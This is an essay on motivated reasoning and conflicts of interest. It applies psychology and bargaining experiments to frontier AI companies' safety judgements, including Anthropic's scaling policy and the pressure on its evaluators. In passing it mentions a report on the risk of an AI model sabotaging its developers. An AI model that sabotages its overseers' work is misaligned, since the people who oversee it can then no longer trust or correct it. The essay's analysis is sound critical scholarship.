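# How sincere beliefs come to track an organization's interests

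## What it means for a sincere belief to follow an interest

The American writer Upton Sinclair lost the 1934 election for governor of California. In his book about the campaign, *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked*, he recalled telling audiences that it is "difficult to get a man to understand something" if "his salary depends upon his not understanding it". The line is in chapter 20 of the 1935 edition, according to WIST (2020), an online collection of quotations. People often credit it to the journalist H. L. Mencken. Garson O'Toole (2017), in *Quote*, a post to a mailing list on American English, traced it to the *San Francisco Chronicle* of 11 December 1934, five weeks after the election.

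The pattern Sinclair described is common. People who run an organization, or work for one, tend to hold beliefs that suit it, and most of them are not lying. Fund managers believe in their funds, and surgeons believe in their operations. Psychologists and economists have studied how this happens, and much of the best evidence comes from finance and medicine. It now matters a good deal at the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, where a fairly small number of people judge how dangerous the product is while owning a share of the proceeds.

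The remark, though, fits several explanations. The man with the salary might understand but pretend not to, or he might steer his thinking away from the awkward conclusion. His employer might have hired him because he already failed to understand, or his colleagues might be keeping the facts from him. He would be equally hard to persuade in each case, but the remedy would differ.

### Belief, sincerity and interest

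To believe something is to take it to be true and be ready to act on it. A belief is sincere if the person would act on it even with no colleague, customer or reporter looking on, regardless of how they came to hold it. A manager who has talked himself into thinking a toy is safe, and gives it to his own children, sincerely believes it is safe, however bad his reasons. A liar says one thing and privately acts on another. Less clear cases fall between the two, such as self-deception and what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning speech made without concern for whether it is true.

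An interest is what an organization or its members gain when someone holds a belief, whether that is money, growth, status or survival. The gain has to come from the belief itself. A drug company profits if its drug works, but for some years it also profits if doctors merely think it works, so it has a stake in what doctors think. Insiders' beliefs can be useful too, since a sales team that has faith in the drug will sell more of it.

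One convenient belief proves very little. Everybody holds thousands of beliefs, and some of them are bound to suit the boss. Tracking is a pattern. Across people, it means that those who gain from a belief hold it more often, or more firmly, than others who have seen the same evidence. Over time, it means that the belief shifts after the interest shifts, with no new evidence to account for the change. Write B for holding the belief, G for gaining from it and E for the evidence a person has seen. Belief tracks interest across people when

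P(B | G, E) > P(B | not G, E).

The inequality needs E on both sides because without it, every expert who earns a living from their expertise would look corrupt. This is also the hardest condition to meet in practice, because insiders usually know more than outsiders, and an outsider can rarely tell how much of a disagreement comes from the extra knowledge and how much from the pay. Even where the inequality holds, it doesn't show what causes the pattern.

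### OpenAI and Anthropic

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Two matter most here because some of their own staff say publicly that the technology might kill everyone.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They worried that a single company might come to control advanced AI, and they promised to develop it for the benefit of humanity, without any need to earn a return. OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019 to pay for computing power, and released ChatGPT in 2022. A group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and handling of safety. They promised research into AI systems that people could understand, steer and rely on. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose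 alongside shareholders' returns. Its main product is the AI model Claude.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both now very large companies. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in a record IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). By 3 December it was worth nearly $2.2 trillion, counting all potential shares (ABC Bourse, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*, 2026). OpenAI has not listed. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, and it has since been trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and now plans to list in the first half of 2027 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, 2026).

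Investors' beliefs about a company can be worth billions of dollars to its founders. Anthropic's shares sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50, fell below $83 within days and passed $121 two weeks after the debut. Opinion about the company's future can change that much in two weeks, making shareholders richer or poorer. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders together own about 10 percent, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 10 percent fall from that price would cost them about $15 billion on paper. OpenAI has something closer to survival at stake. It lost about $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Financial Times account relayed by Radar Digital, and a company losing money at that rate needs investors to keep believing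 in it.

It is hard to tell from the founders' private conduct whether they believe in the company themselves. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each decided to sell about $280 million of shares, and ABC Bourse reported that this put some investors off. The average founder's holding was worth about $21 billion at the offering price, so a sale of that size is a little over 1 percent of an average holding. A person might sell that much to buy a house and give some money away, whether they had complete faith in the company or private doubts about it.

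### Six explanations for a match

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned publicly. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported his account of the two companies in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing anyway, because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly and that Anthropic therefore had the best chance of building very powerful AI safely.

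That theory is convenient for Anthropic because, if it is right, the safest course for the world is also the one that makes Anthropic biggest. How might many people at one company come to assert it?

Perhaps nobody in the organization believes the theory, and people repeat it because it sounds better than saying they want the money. There would then be no sincere belief to explain, but lying belongs among the possible explanations because it can look the same as sincere belief from outside. Private messages are the best way to detect it.

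Or they might have learned it from evidence. People inside these companies see test results that outsiders do not, and those results may favour the theory. Belief and interest can match because some third thing produced both, as when a good product makes its engineers confident and its maker rich. This could also be true of another belief Nolan gives. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. A seller of powerful models would like that to be true. The tests may also support it, although Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse when a stronger model does go wrong. People who had learned this from evidence would give it up if the evidence changed, even in a quarter when doing so was expensive.

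A third possibility is motivated reasoning, in which the wish for a particular conclusion affects which evidence a person seeks, how they judge it and when they stop looking. An engineer who owns shares in their company accepts a report of carelessness at a rival but looks for flaws in a similar report about their own company. This doesn't feel like cheating to the engineer. The double standard reveals the bias, and an experimenter can measure it by showing people equally good evidence for both sides.

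Selection can make employees' beliefs match their organization's interests without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 researchers could work at a company, and half of them think its project is defensible. If 20 percent of those who think so join, and 2 percent of the rest, the company hires 100 believers and 10 doubters. About 91 percent of its staff then hold the belief, compared with 50 percent of the field. All of them may have reasoned carefully, years before anyone offered them a job. Promotions and resignations can then widen the gap between the staff and the field.

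The fault can also lie in the information people receive. If subordinates soften bad news to avoid annoying the chief executive, the executive may draw the correct conclusion from their reports and still be badly wrong. The subordinates' interest has then shaped the executive's belief through what they report. Information can also lose its awkward parts as it passes from leaders to staff.

Finally, the belief may have come first and led people to found or join the company, which then gave them the interest. This is surely part of the explanation at Anthropic, whose founders worried about AI before they owned any of the company. A belief that someone held before having a stake in the company cannot have come from that stake. But the founders already had careers in AI, which gave them some interest in believing that good people should be building it. And even if their founding beliefs did not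 come from an interest, later ones may have, such as those behind the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models.

These explanations can all be true at once. A company could begin with founders who believed the theory on decent evidence, hire people who found it convincing and pay them in shares. Its managers could then learn which worries the leadership likes to hear about. The explanations also partly answer different questions, since why the founders first held the belief is separate from why it persists five years and two trillion dollars later. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, gave two reasons in Nolan's article for why companies keep building something they think could cause human extinction: commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both are reasons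 to carry on. An observer can learn which one is driving a company's decisions only when the two would lead to different choices, such as when a competitor turns out to be careful or when carrying on stops being profitable.

### Between conspiracy and a clean bill of health

People arguing about Anthropic's leaders often assume either that they are faithfully pursuing the company's mission and all is well, or that they are secretly after profit and have agreed to deceive their staff. A commenter in one online forum debate, who wrote as someone who contributes to Anthropic's work, thought neither view was much help. The commenter found coordinated deception extremely implausible, partly because the company is full of people who would make terrible co-conspirators, having quit OpenAI in protest at that sort of conduct.

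The commenter pictured leaders with broadly good intentions who still harm the mission. They might have mistaken or biased beliefs about what would serve it. Under social pressure, they might also report things selectively, in a self-serving way that does not feel like deception to them. The commenter also listed more ordinary causes: less committed employees acting without enough oversight, decision-makers who did not consider some consequence, incompetence, and tasks that get overlooked in a big organization. The commenter assumed that all this happens to some degree, and thought the useful questions were how much and where.

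This is a better starting point than either extreme because it allows for sincere people doing real damage without attributing everything to interest. Only the biased beliefs and the selective reports have much to do with interest, and the rest happens in any large office. Some evidence also supports the argument against conspiracy. When Coxon resigned, Marks and another team lead at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, publicly confirmed parts of the criticism and kept their jobs, which wouldn't happen in a well-run conspiracy. But principled colleagues protect much better against lies than against an error they sincerely share. The commenter also has a stake in the answer, because they were asking whether their own work there did more harm than good.

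The critic whose post had started the debate agreed that the two extreme pictures were unhelpful and that the list was closer to the truth. The critic still hoped to lower readers' trust in two named leaders and to increase pressure for governance that would work even if the leaders were untrustworthy. If sincere leaders can go wrong in all these ways, knowing that they are sincere is not enough to decide whether to rely on them.

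### Suspect causes and true beliefs

A belief can have a disreputable cause and still be true. For example, a person might believe a bridge is sound only because their brother built it, and the bridge might still be sound. Someone who concludes that a belief is false because of where it came from commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

A suspect cause makes a belief weaker evidence for other people. Suppose a product has a 60 percent chance of being safe before anyone gives an opinion. An impartial engineer would call it safe 90 percent of the time if it is safe and 20 percent of the time if it is not, so hearing "safe" from this engineer should raise a listener's estimate to about 87 percent. An engineer with a large bonus at stake would sincerely judge it safe 95 percent of the time if it is safe and 80 percent of the time if it is not, so hearing "safe" from this engineer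 should raise the estimate only to about 64 percent. The second engineer's opinion is very weak evidence that the product is safe, but it gives no reason to lower the estimate below 60 percent.

But if the engineer with the bonus says "unsafe", the figure should drop from 60 percent to 27 percent. A report deserves much more attention when it goes against the interest of the person making it.

Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Marks added that more senior employees were more concerned. These statements seem to go against Anthropic's interest, since it was then about to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, and alarm among its researchers fits that reputation. Outsiders' views are a better check. In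 a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. So belief in the danger is not limited to people whose employer's reputation benefits from it. But the survey doesn't support the further belief that Anthropic should be the one to build the technology, which is the belief that benefits the company most.

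## How people reason towards a conclusion they want

People cannot believe whatever they like. A student who has failed every mathematics exam may badly want to be good at mathematics, but will have trouble believing it. Still, people's beliefs lean towards what they want, and psychologists argued for years about whether the desire causes this. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that the results of experiments on self-serving belief could all be explained without desire. For example, someone who usually does well has good reason to blame a single failure on bad luck, whatever they would like to be true.

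*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, shaped later research. Kunda argued that wishes influence beliefs through the ordinary steps of thinking. A person who wants a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and believes the conclusion only if they can build one. Even with this limit, called the plausibility constraint, people can reach many of the conclusions they want, because they don't notice that they are using only part of what they know, or that with a different wish they might have built a decent case for the opposite.

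### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Experimenters create an accuracy goal by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgement to others. People in that position rely less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when they grade essays. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the warning helped people who heard it before they saw the evidence, but made no difference if they heard it afterwards, just before giving their judgement.

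Most people at work want to reach an accurate conclusion and also want a particular conclusion to be true. A safety tester wants to know whether the product is dangerous and also hopes that it isn't. Kunda suspected that the wish for accuracy could strengthen the influence of that hope. People who will face serious consequences for a mistake think harder, and harder thinking can produce a better justification for the answer they wanted. Nobody had properly tested this by 1990. If Kunda was right, caring a great deal about safety does not protect a person from wishful conclusions about it.

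### From the question to the stopping point

The question people ask can bias their reasoning. In a 1979 experiment by Snyder and Cantor, people read a long account of somebody's behaviour and judged, days later, whether that person would suit a job for an extravert or, in another group, a job for an introvert. Both groups mostly remembered facts that fitted the job they were considering, and rated the person as better suited to it than the other group did. They had no stake in the answer, but people tend to test an idea by looking for things that agree with it. Kunda therefore thought that wanting a conclusion might bias people's reasoning just by affecting which question they ask. An engineer who asks "is this model safe enough to release?" will collect reasons to say yes, and will take different facts from the same test results than an engineer who asks "how could this model hurt someone?"

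People then search for evidence, often starting with their own memories. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some people to think well of introversion and others to think well of extraversion, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. Those who had come to admire introversion recalled introverted moments first, and recalled more of them. The plausibility constraint still limited how far people's views of themselves moved. Extraverts in these experiments shifted their view of themselves a little, but still saw themselves as more extraverted than the introverts did.

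People also check unwelcome evidence more closely. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each side criticized the study it disliked for flaws such as small samples or missing controls. These criticisms were reasonable, but the readers could have made them about the other study too. Asking people how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite removed this double standard, while telling them to be objective did not.

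The conclusion people want can even affect which rules of inference they use. When people estimate how likely it is that a witness identified a cab's colour correctly, they usually ignore how common cabs of that colour are. Ginossar and Trope asked some people to answer as the lawyer for the cab company under suspicion, and these people did take it into account, which was correct and also helped their client.

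Finally, people can stop searching when they reach an answer they like. Kunda described a person who dislikes a study's result and asks whether the method is faulty, then whether the researcher is incompetent, then whether the results are weak, stopping when the answer to one of these questions is yes. The same person would not have asked even the first question if they had liked the result.

### Rerunning the test until it gives the right answer

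The stopping rule can do a lot of damage even when every other step is honest. Suppose a company has a test for dangerous AI models. The test flags danger with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. Before the test, the odds are even. If the company runs the test once and gets "safe", the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20.

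Now suppose the team reruns the test whenever it comes back "danger", and accepts the first "safe". With two tries, a dangerous model fails to get a "safe" only if the test flags it both times, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. So a dangerous model ends up with a "safe" report 36 percent of the time. A safe model gets one 96 percent of the time. The chance of danger after a "safe" report is now 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.96), or 27 percent. For n tries, assuming each run is independent of the others, it is

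(1 − 0.8ⁿ) / [(1 − 0.8ⁿ) + (1 − 0.2ⁿ)].

| Tries allowed | Dangerous model gets a "safe" report | Safe model gets a "safe" report | Chance of danger after a "safe" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 27% |
| 3 | 49% | 99% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% | 40% |

With enough tries the figure approaches 50 percent, which is where the company started, and the report is worthless.

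The 40 percent is what an outsider should think if they know the team's rule but see only the final report. A team member may also know the earlier results. If the test came back "danger" four times and then "safe", each "danger" multiplied the odds of danger by four and the "safe" divided them by four. The team reports "safe" even though the odds of danger are then 64 to 1, which means the model is almost certainly dangerous.

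Careful people do this because each rerun is sensible on its own. The test wrongly flags one safe model in five, so any particular alarm could be false, and a false alarm might delay a useful product for months. Someone looks into the alarm and finds a wrong setting or a badly worded prompt, and often the fault is real. Good scientists repeat surprising results, and repeating the test helps if the team treats both answers alike. If the team always runs the test three times and goes with the majority, a model judged "safe" has only a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 33 percent if the team allows up to three tries and takes the first "safe". An inspector who looked at each rerun separately would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is that nobody checked for wrong settings after a "safe" result.

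### Wishes or prior beliefs?

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reviewed the research on motivated reasoning in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* and found that psychologists had reproduced the basic effect many times, with different topics and methods. The reviewers think much less is settled about what sets it off, which mental steps produce it and how to tell it apart from other causes of bias.

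The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. People remember agreeable information slightly better on average, but the effect varies a lot between studies. They also prefer to read things they agree with, though they sometimes seek out the other side to argue with it. The evidence is clearest for bias in how they judge information once they have it, but researchers disagree about whether people apply different standards to unwelcome evidence or just put more effort into examining it. Studies also disagree about whether better reasoners are less biased, and some find that they use their skill to defend what they already thought.

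The hardest problem, which the critics raised in the 1970s, is that people usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so the same behaviour could come from the wish or the belief. Take a tester who has good grounds for being 95 percent sure that a model is safe. After one "danger" result from the test above, this tester should put the chance of danger at 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 percent. The tester is right to suspect that the alarm is false, because it probably is, and a tester with no wish for the model to be safe would suspect the same.

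Some experiments separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs by randomly assigning what people have reason to want. Klein and Kunda told people they would play a history quiz either with or against a man who had just got a perfect score on sample questions. Those who expected him to be their partner thought he was better at history than those who expected him to be their opponent, who thought luck played a larger part in the game. Because the groups were random, a difference in prior beliefs is a poor explanation. A more recent study by Celniker and Ditto, which Hutmacher and colleagues describe, measured separately whether people thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Both affected how people rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy. It seems likely that prior beliefs explain a good part of the data and wishes explain some of the rest.

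Prior beliefs also only partly excuse dismissing an unwelcome result. The tester who starts out 95 percent sure of safety may suspect a false alarm, but should still raise the estimated chance of danger from 5 percent to 17 percent, and raise it again if the next run gives the same result. If that initial confidence came from years of accepting the first "safe" result, the tester is using earlier bias to justify ignoring new evidence.

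### Ambiguous evidence and good causes

The need for a plausible justification limits people most when the facts are clear. Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning seems especially common when information is open to interpretation. For example, Kunda reports in a review that people tend to rate themselves above average on vague traits such as sensitivity, which they can define to suit themselves. They do this less when the trait has a plain meaning or the researcher supplies a definition. People likewise have more room to reach the conclusion they want when a term like "dangerous capability" has no agreed meaning, or when two reasonable experts could interpret the same result differently.

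People may also feel less constrained by evidence when they think a belief is morally valuable. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, tested Kunda's assumption that people need to see themselves as objective. In two initial studies, they asked 347 people about claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". People still believed 17 percent of the claims that they said their evidence did not favour. This rose to 43 percent for the fifth of claims that they thought it most morally valuable to believe, such as ones that would make them more helpful to others. Thinking that a belief would make life easier had no comparable effect once the researchers accounted for moral value.

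The next experiment used two real studies of tipping, both done in Houston in the 1990s with similar methods. One found that white customers left larger tips than non-white customers, and the other found no difference. The researchers gave each of 1,070 people one of the studies to read, with or without its results. People who read only the methods of the study that found a difference rated its quality 3.84 out of 7 on average, while those who also saw its results rated it 3.49. Seeing the results made no difference to ratings of the other study. Surprise probably doesn't explain the lower rating, because people in a pilot survey had guessed, on average, that Black customers tipped less.

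Readers who saw the unwelcome result were more likely to say, correctly, that concern about disrespect had influenced them. Across the experiment, 74 percent of readers said the concern had influenced them by the right amount. In a later experiment, 800 people read about research on puberty blockers for adolescents with gender dysphoria. Whether they accepted the findings depended partly on which mistake they thought would do more harm, even after the researchers allowed for their prior beliefs. Again, about three quarters thought they had given these worries the right weight.

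It is reasonable to want more evidence before acting on a claim if a mistake would hurt people. But the possible harm is a reason to act cautiously, and it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. The shift in the tipping experiment was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the participants were internet volunteers with nothing at stake.

Even so, the result matters for a company with a mission. An employee who thinks the world will be safer if their company stays ahead has a moral reason, as well as a financial one, to hope that a test comes back "safe". People who notice money influencing their judgement will probably be embarrassed and try to correct for it, but if they notice a good cause influencing it, they may feel that it should.

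### The pressure to say that a model is not dangerous

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards that a model at each level would need. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it was to pause. The policy had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened in the second version. Under the wider clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones.

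Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. By then, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability levels within two years, and Karnofsky could see no way of having the safeguards ready in time without stopping or nearly stopping development. Declaring that a model had reached one of those levels would do Anthropic great harm and, in Karnofsky's view, do the public little good. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the people making the assessment faced "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". They faced similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

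This is a very clear directional goal, and the evidence was also ambiguous. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against the misuse of its models for weapons because it could not rule the danger out. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The evidence on whether its models could automate AI research was becoming ambiguous too. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

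Anthropic's record gives some support to Karnofsky's view that the calls were reasonable. It accepted the burden of stronger protections in 2025 without proof that it needed them, and in February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 instead of relying only on its judgement that the model fell below the line. But when the evidence allows two answers, pressure can settle which one people choose without anyone making an unreasonable call, and on Kunda's account the choice will look sound to the person who made it. A better check would be whether staff examined reassuring results as hard as alarming ones. Anthropic's earlier testing is a discouraging sign. In October 2024 it disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had missed much,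 and the omission may have been a plain oversight, but leaving these techniques out makes a model look weaker than it is, which was convenient for Anthropic.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure isn't quite an admission against interest either, because Karnofsky had been arguing since February 2025 for loosening the policy, and the pressure was one of the main arguments for doing so.

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the changes. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It kept the protections it already had, but turned some of the tougher ones it had promised for later, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also kept only the higher of its two thresholds for automated AI research, which a model meets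 if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. Its other reason was the bad incentive Karnofsky described. Staff should find it easier to say "this model is dangerous" if saying so no longer forces the company to stop. Karnofsky added that strict promises are hard to get right years ahead and can push safety work towards the wrong things. Critics worry that looser policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky considers this objection fair but incomplete.

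The critics think Anthropic gave up a promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Many people had thought the commitment to pause was binding, and some felt misled. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and argue that if no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. They were rather negative about the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep.

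The timing fits both readings. Karnofsky began pressing for the change a year before it happened, so it was not a last-minute attempt to get around one awkward test result. But Anthropic already expected to reach the expensive thresholds fairly soon, and it would have been glad to find both of its reasons for the change. There is separate evidence on whether fixing a rule in advance makes judgement more honest.

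The incentive argument is good but incomplete. Under version 3, a "danger" finding does less harm to Anthropic than it did before, but a company that sells AI models will always prefer to find no danger. Anthropic can also now defend a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk competitors already create, which gives it a new conclusion to hope for. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve any Risk Report that relies on this argument. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to ask for an outside review.

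Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in November 2026 it partly did. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The old policy's pause would have covered development as well as release. But this was still a costly decision for a company that sells AI models, and Anthropic no longer had the commitment that might once have forced it.

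## How pay and role change what people believe

The man in Sinclair's remark might understand but pretend not to. One way to find out is to offer him money for the right answer, which gives him a reason to stop pretending. If he still gives the wrong answer, he probably believes it.

Researchers have run versions of this test since the early 1990s, mostly on students. They can't give students a career to protect, so they randomly assign them to opposite sides of a dispute, show everyone the same evidence and ask them to predict the outcome. Researchers can detect a bias without knowing the right answer, because an outcome has only one true probability (Spamann 2020, *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*). If people on each side predict their own victory more often than their opponents predict it for them, at least one side must be wrong.

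### A motorcycle accident

The best-known of these experiments uses a 27-page file about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student plays the motorcyclist, who is suing for $100,000, and another plays the driver. A real judge has read the same file and awarded $30,560, but the students don't know the amount. Each student guesses the award and earns a bonus for coming close. The two then have half an hour to agree on a settlement, and both pay legal fees for every five minutes they negotiate. If they can't agree, the judge's award applies.

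*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in a series of these experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. The paper's own study used 98 business students, whose bargaining results counted towards a course grade. In the 26 pairs who bargained in the usual way, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $21,800 more than defendants did, and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle.

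The bonus alone doesn't prove that the students believed their guesses. In one version it was $1 for a guess within $5,000 of the award. Suppose a plaintiff privately expects $30,000, and that guess has a 40 percent chance of winning the bonus. Out of loyalty to the role, the plaintiff says $45,000, which has a 10 percent chance. For a bonus b, the expected cost of shading the guess is

b × (chance if honest − chance if shaded) = $1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 30 cents.

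Many students would give up 30 cents to stay in character, so whether they went on to settle is better evidence of what they believed. The pairs who failed to settle had disagreed about the judge's ruling by $41,800 on average, compared with $6,562 for the pairs who settled. People who held out were paying fees to get a ruling they expected to like. Still, some people might be both optimistic and stubborn, in which case their optimism didn't cause the failure to settle.

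A 1995 experiment with the same file dealt with this by varying when students learned their roles. Autor (2006), an economist, describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, lecture notes from MIT. One group learned their roles before reading the file and predicting the outcome. The other group learned them afterward, just before bargaining. Once the bargaining began, both groups had the same facts, the same money at stake and the same reasons to bluff, but the students who had known their roles while reading settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers and also found fewer settlements among people who knew their roles early, though the effect was substantially smaller.

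This is probably because reading a file in a biased way is easier than changing an unbiased estimate afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), reviewing these experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, which fits Kunda's account of how wishes affect reasoning. Employees are nearly always in the same position as the first group. A safety tester knows who pays their salary before they open the test results, and has no earlier, neutral reading to rely on.

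The bias in these experiments was also easy to reduce. Babcock and colleagues asked the students in another 23 pairs to write down the weaknesses in their own case before making their predictions. The gap between the two sides fell to under $5,000, and 96 percent of the pairs settled. Evidently, the students could already see these weaknesses but had given them too little weight. The researchers had earlier tried warning people about the bias, which made no difference. Those who were warned expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

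### Auditors and hired agents

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of outsiders, but the company hires the auditor. This is a conflict of interest, in which a person's private gain depends on a judgement that is supposed to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five made-up cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

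These auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". But they weren't paid for accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they believed the accounts were acceptable or just thought that a company's auditor should be more accommodating.

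Moore and colleagues tested private belief in two further experiments, using members of the public rather than auditors. Each experiment had 112 participants in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and agents whose private estimates came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The clients never saw these estimates, and agents could only lose money by giving dishonest ones, so the role had probably changed what the agents believed.

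The experiment also varied how agents earned their fee. Some got a flat $9, some got more when their client got a better price, and some depended on their client to reward them with future business. How they were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates. Even agents on the flat fee, who had nothing to gain from a high or low value, gave estimates that favoured their client. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who openly take a side for money can attribute their behaviour to the money, and so feel less need to change their minds.

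If so, the job itself changes what people believe, rather than the salary Sinclair blamed. But the experiment had only 56 agents across the three payment methods, fewer than 20 for each, and their fees were a few dollars. An experiment this small could easily miss a real effect of pay, and it is not a sound basis for predicting how people with millions of dollars in shares would behave.

Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested money more directly in *Bribing the Self*, again by varying when people received information. Advisers learned that they would earn a commission on one product either before or after they had judged the products for themselves. Those who learned of it before judging recommended that product more often. Both groups stood to earn the same commission, so greed alone can't explain the difference. Some advisers seem to take the money only if they can first persuade themselves that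 the advice is good. An adviser who has already judged another product to be better, and then recommends this one for the commission, has changed what they report without changing what they believe.

The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments also admitted that their role had biased them, but they greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents in the pay experiment thought that their role had lowered their private estimates by $0.13 million on average, yet those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the other experiment, which varied how well agents knew their clients, 57 percent of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent of all agents were that close. Getting to know the client made no significant difference to the bias.

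### Taking a side without an interest

An agent who has advised a seller may still feel loyal to the seller when giving a private estimate. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) tried to remove that motive too. They asked 149 students in Bonn to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a case about money stolen from an office safe. The students spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for their side. Once their work for that side was over, they predicted how a real German court had decided the case, and earned an extra €5 if they were right. Of the prosecution interns, 64 percent predicted a conviction, compared with 50 percent of the defence interns.

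A second experiment, with 92 students, raised the prize to €100. The researchers paid it in only one case in ten, so a correct answer was worth about €10 on average. The students took nearly twice as long to decide, but the gap was no smaller, at 56 percent to 40 percent. With fewer students, however, it was only marginally significant.

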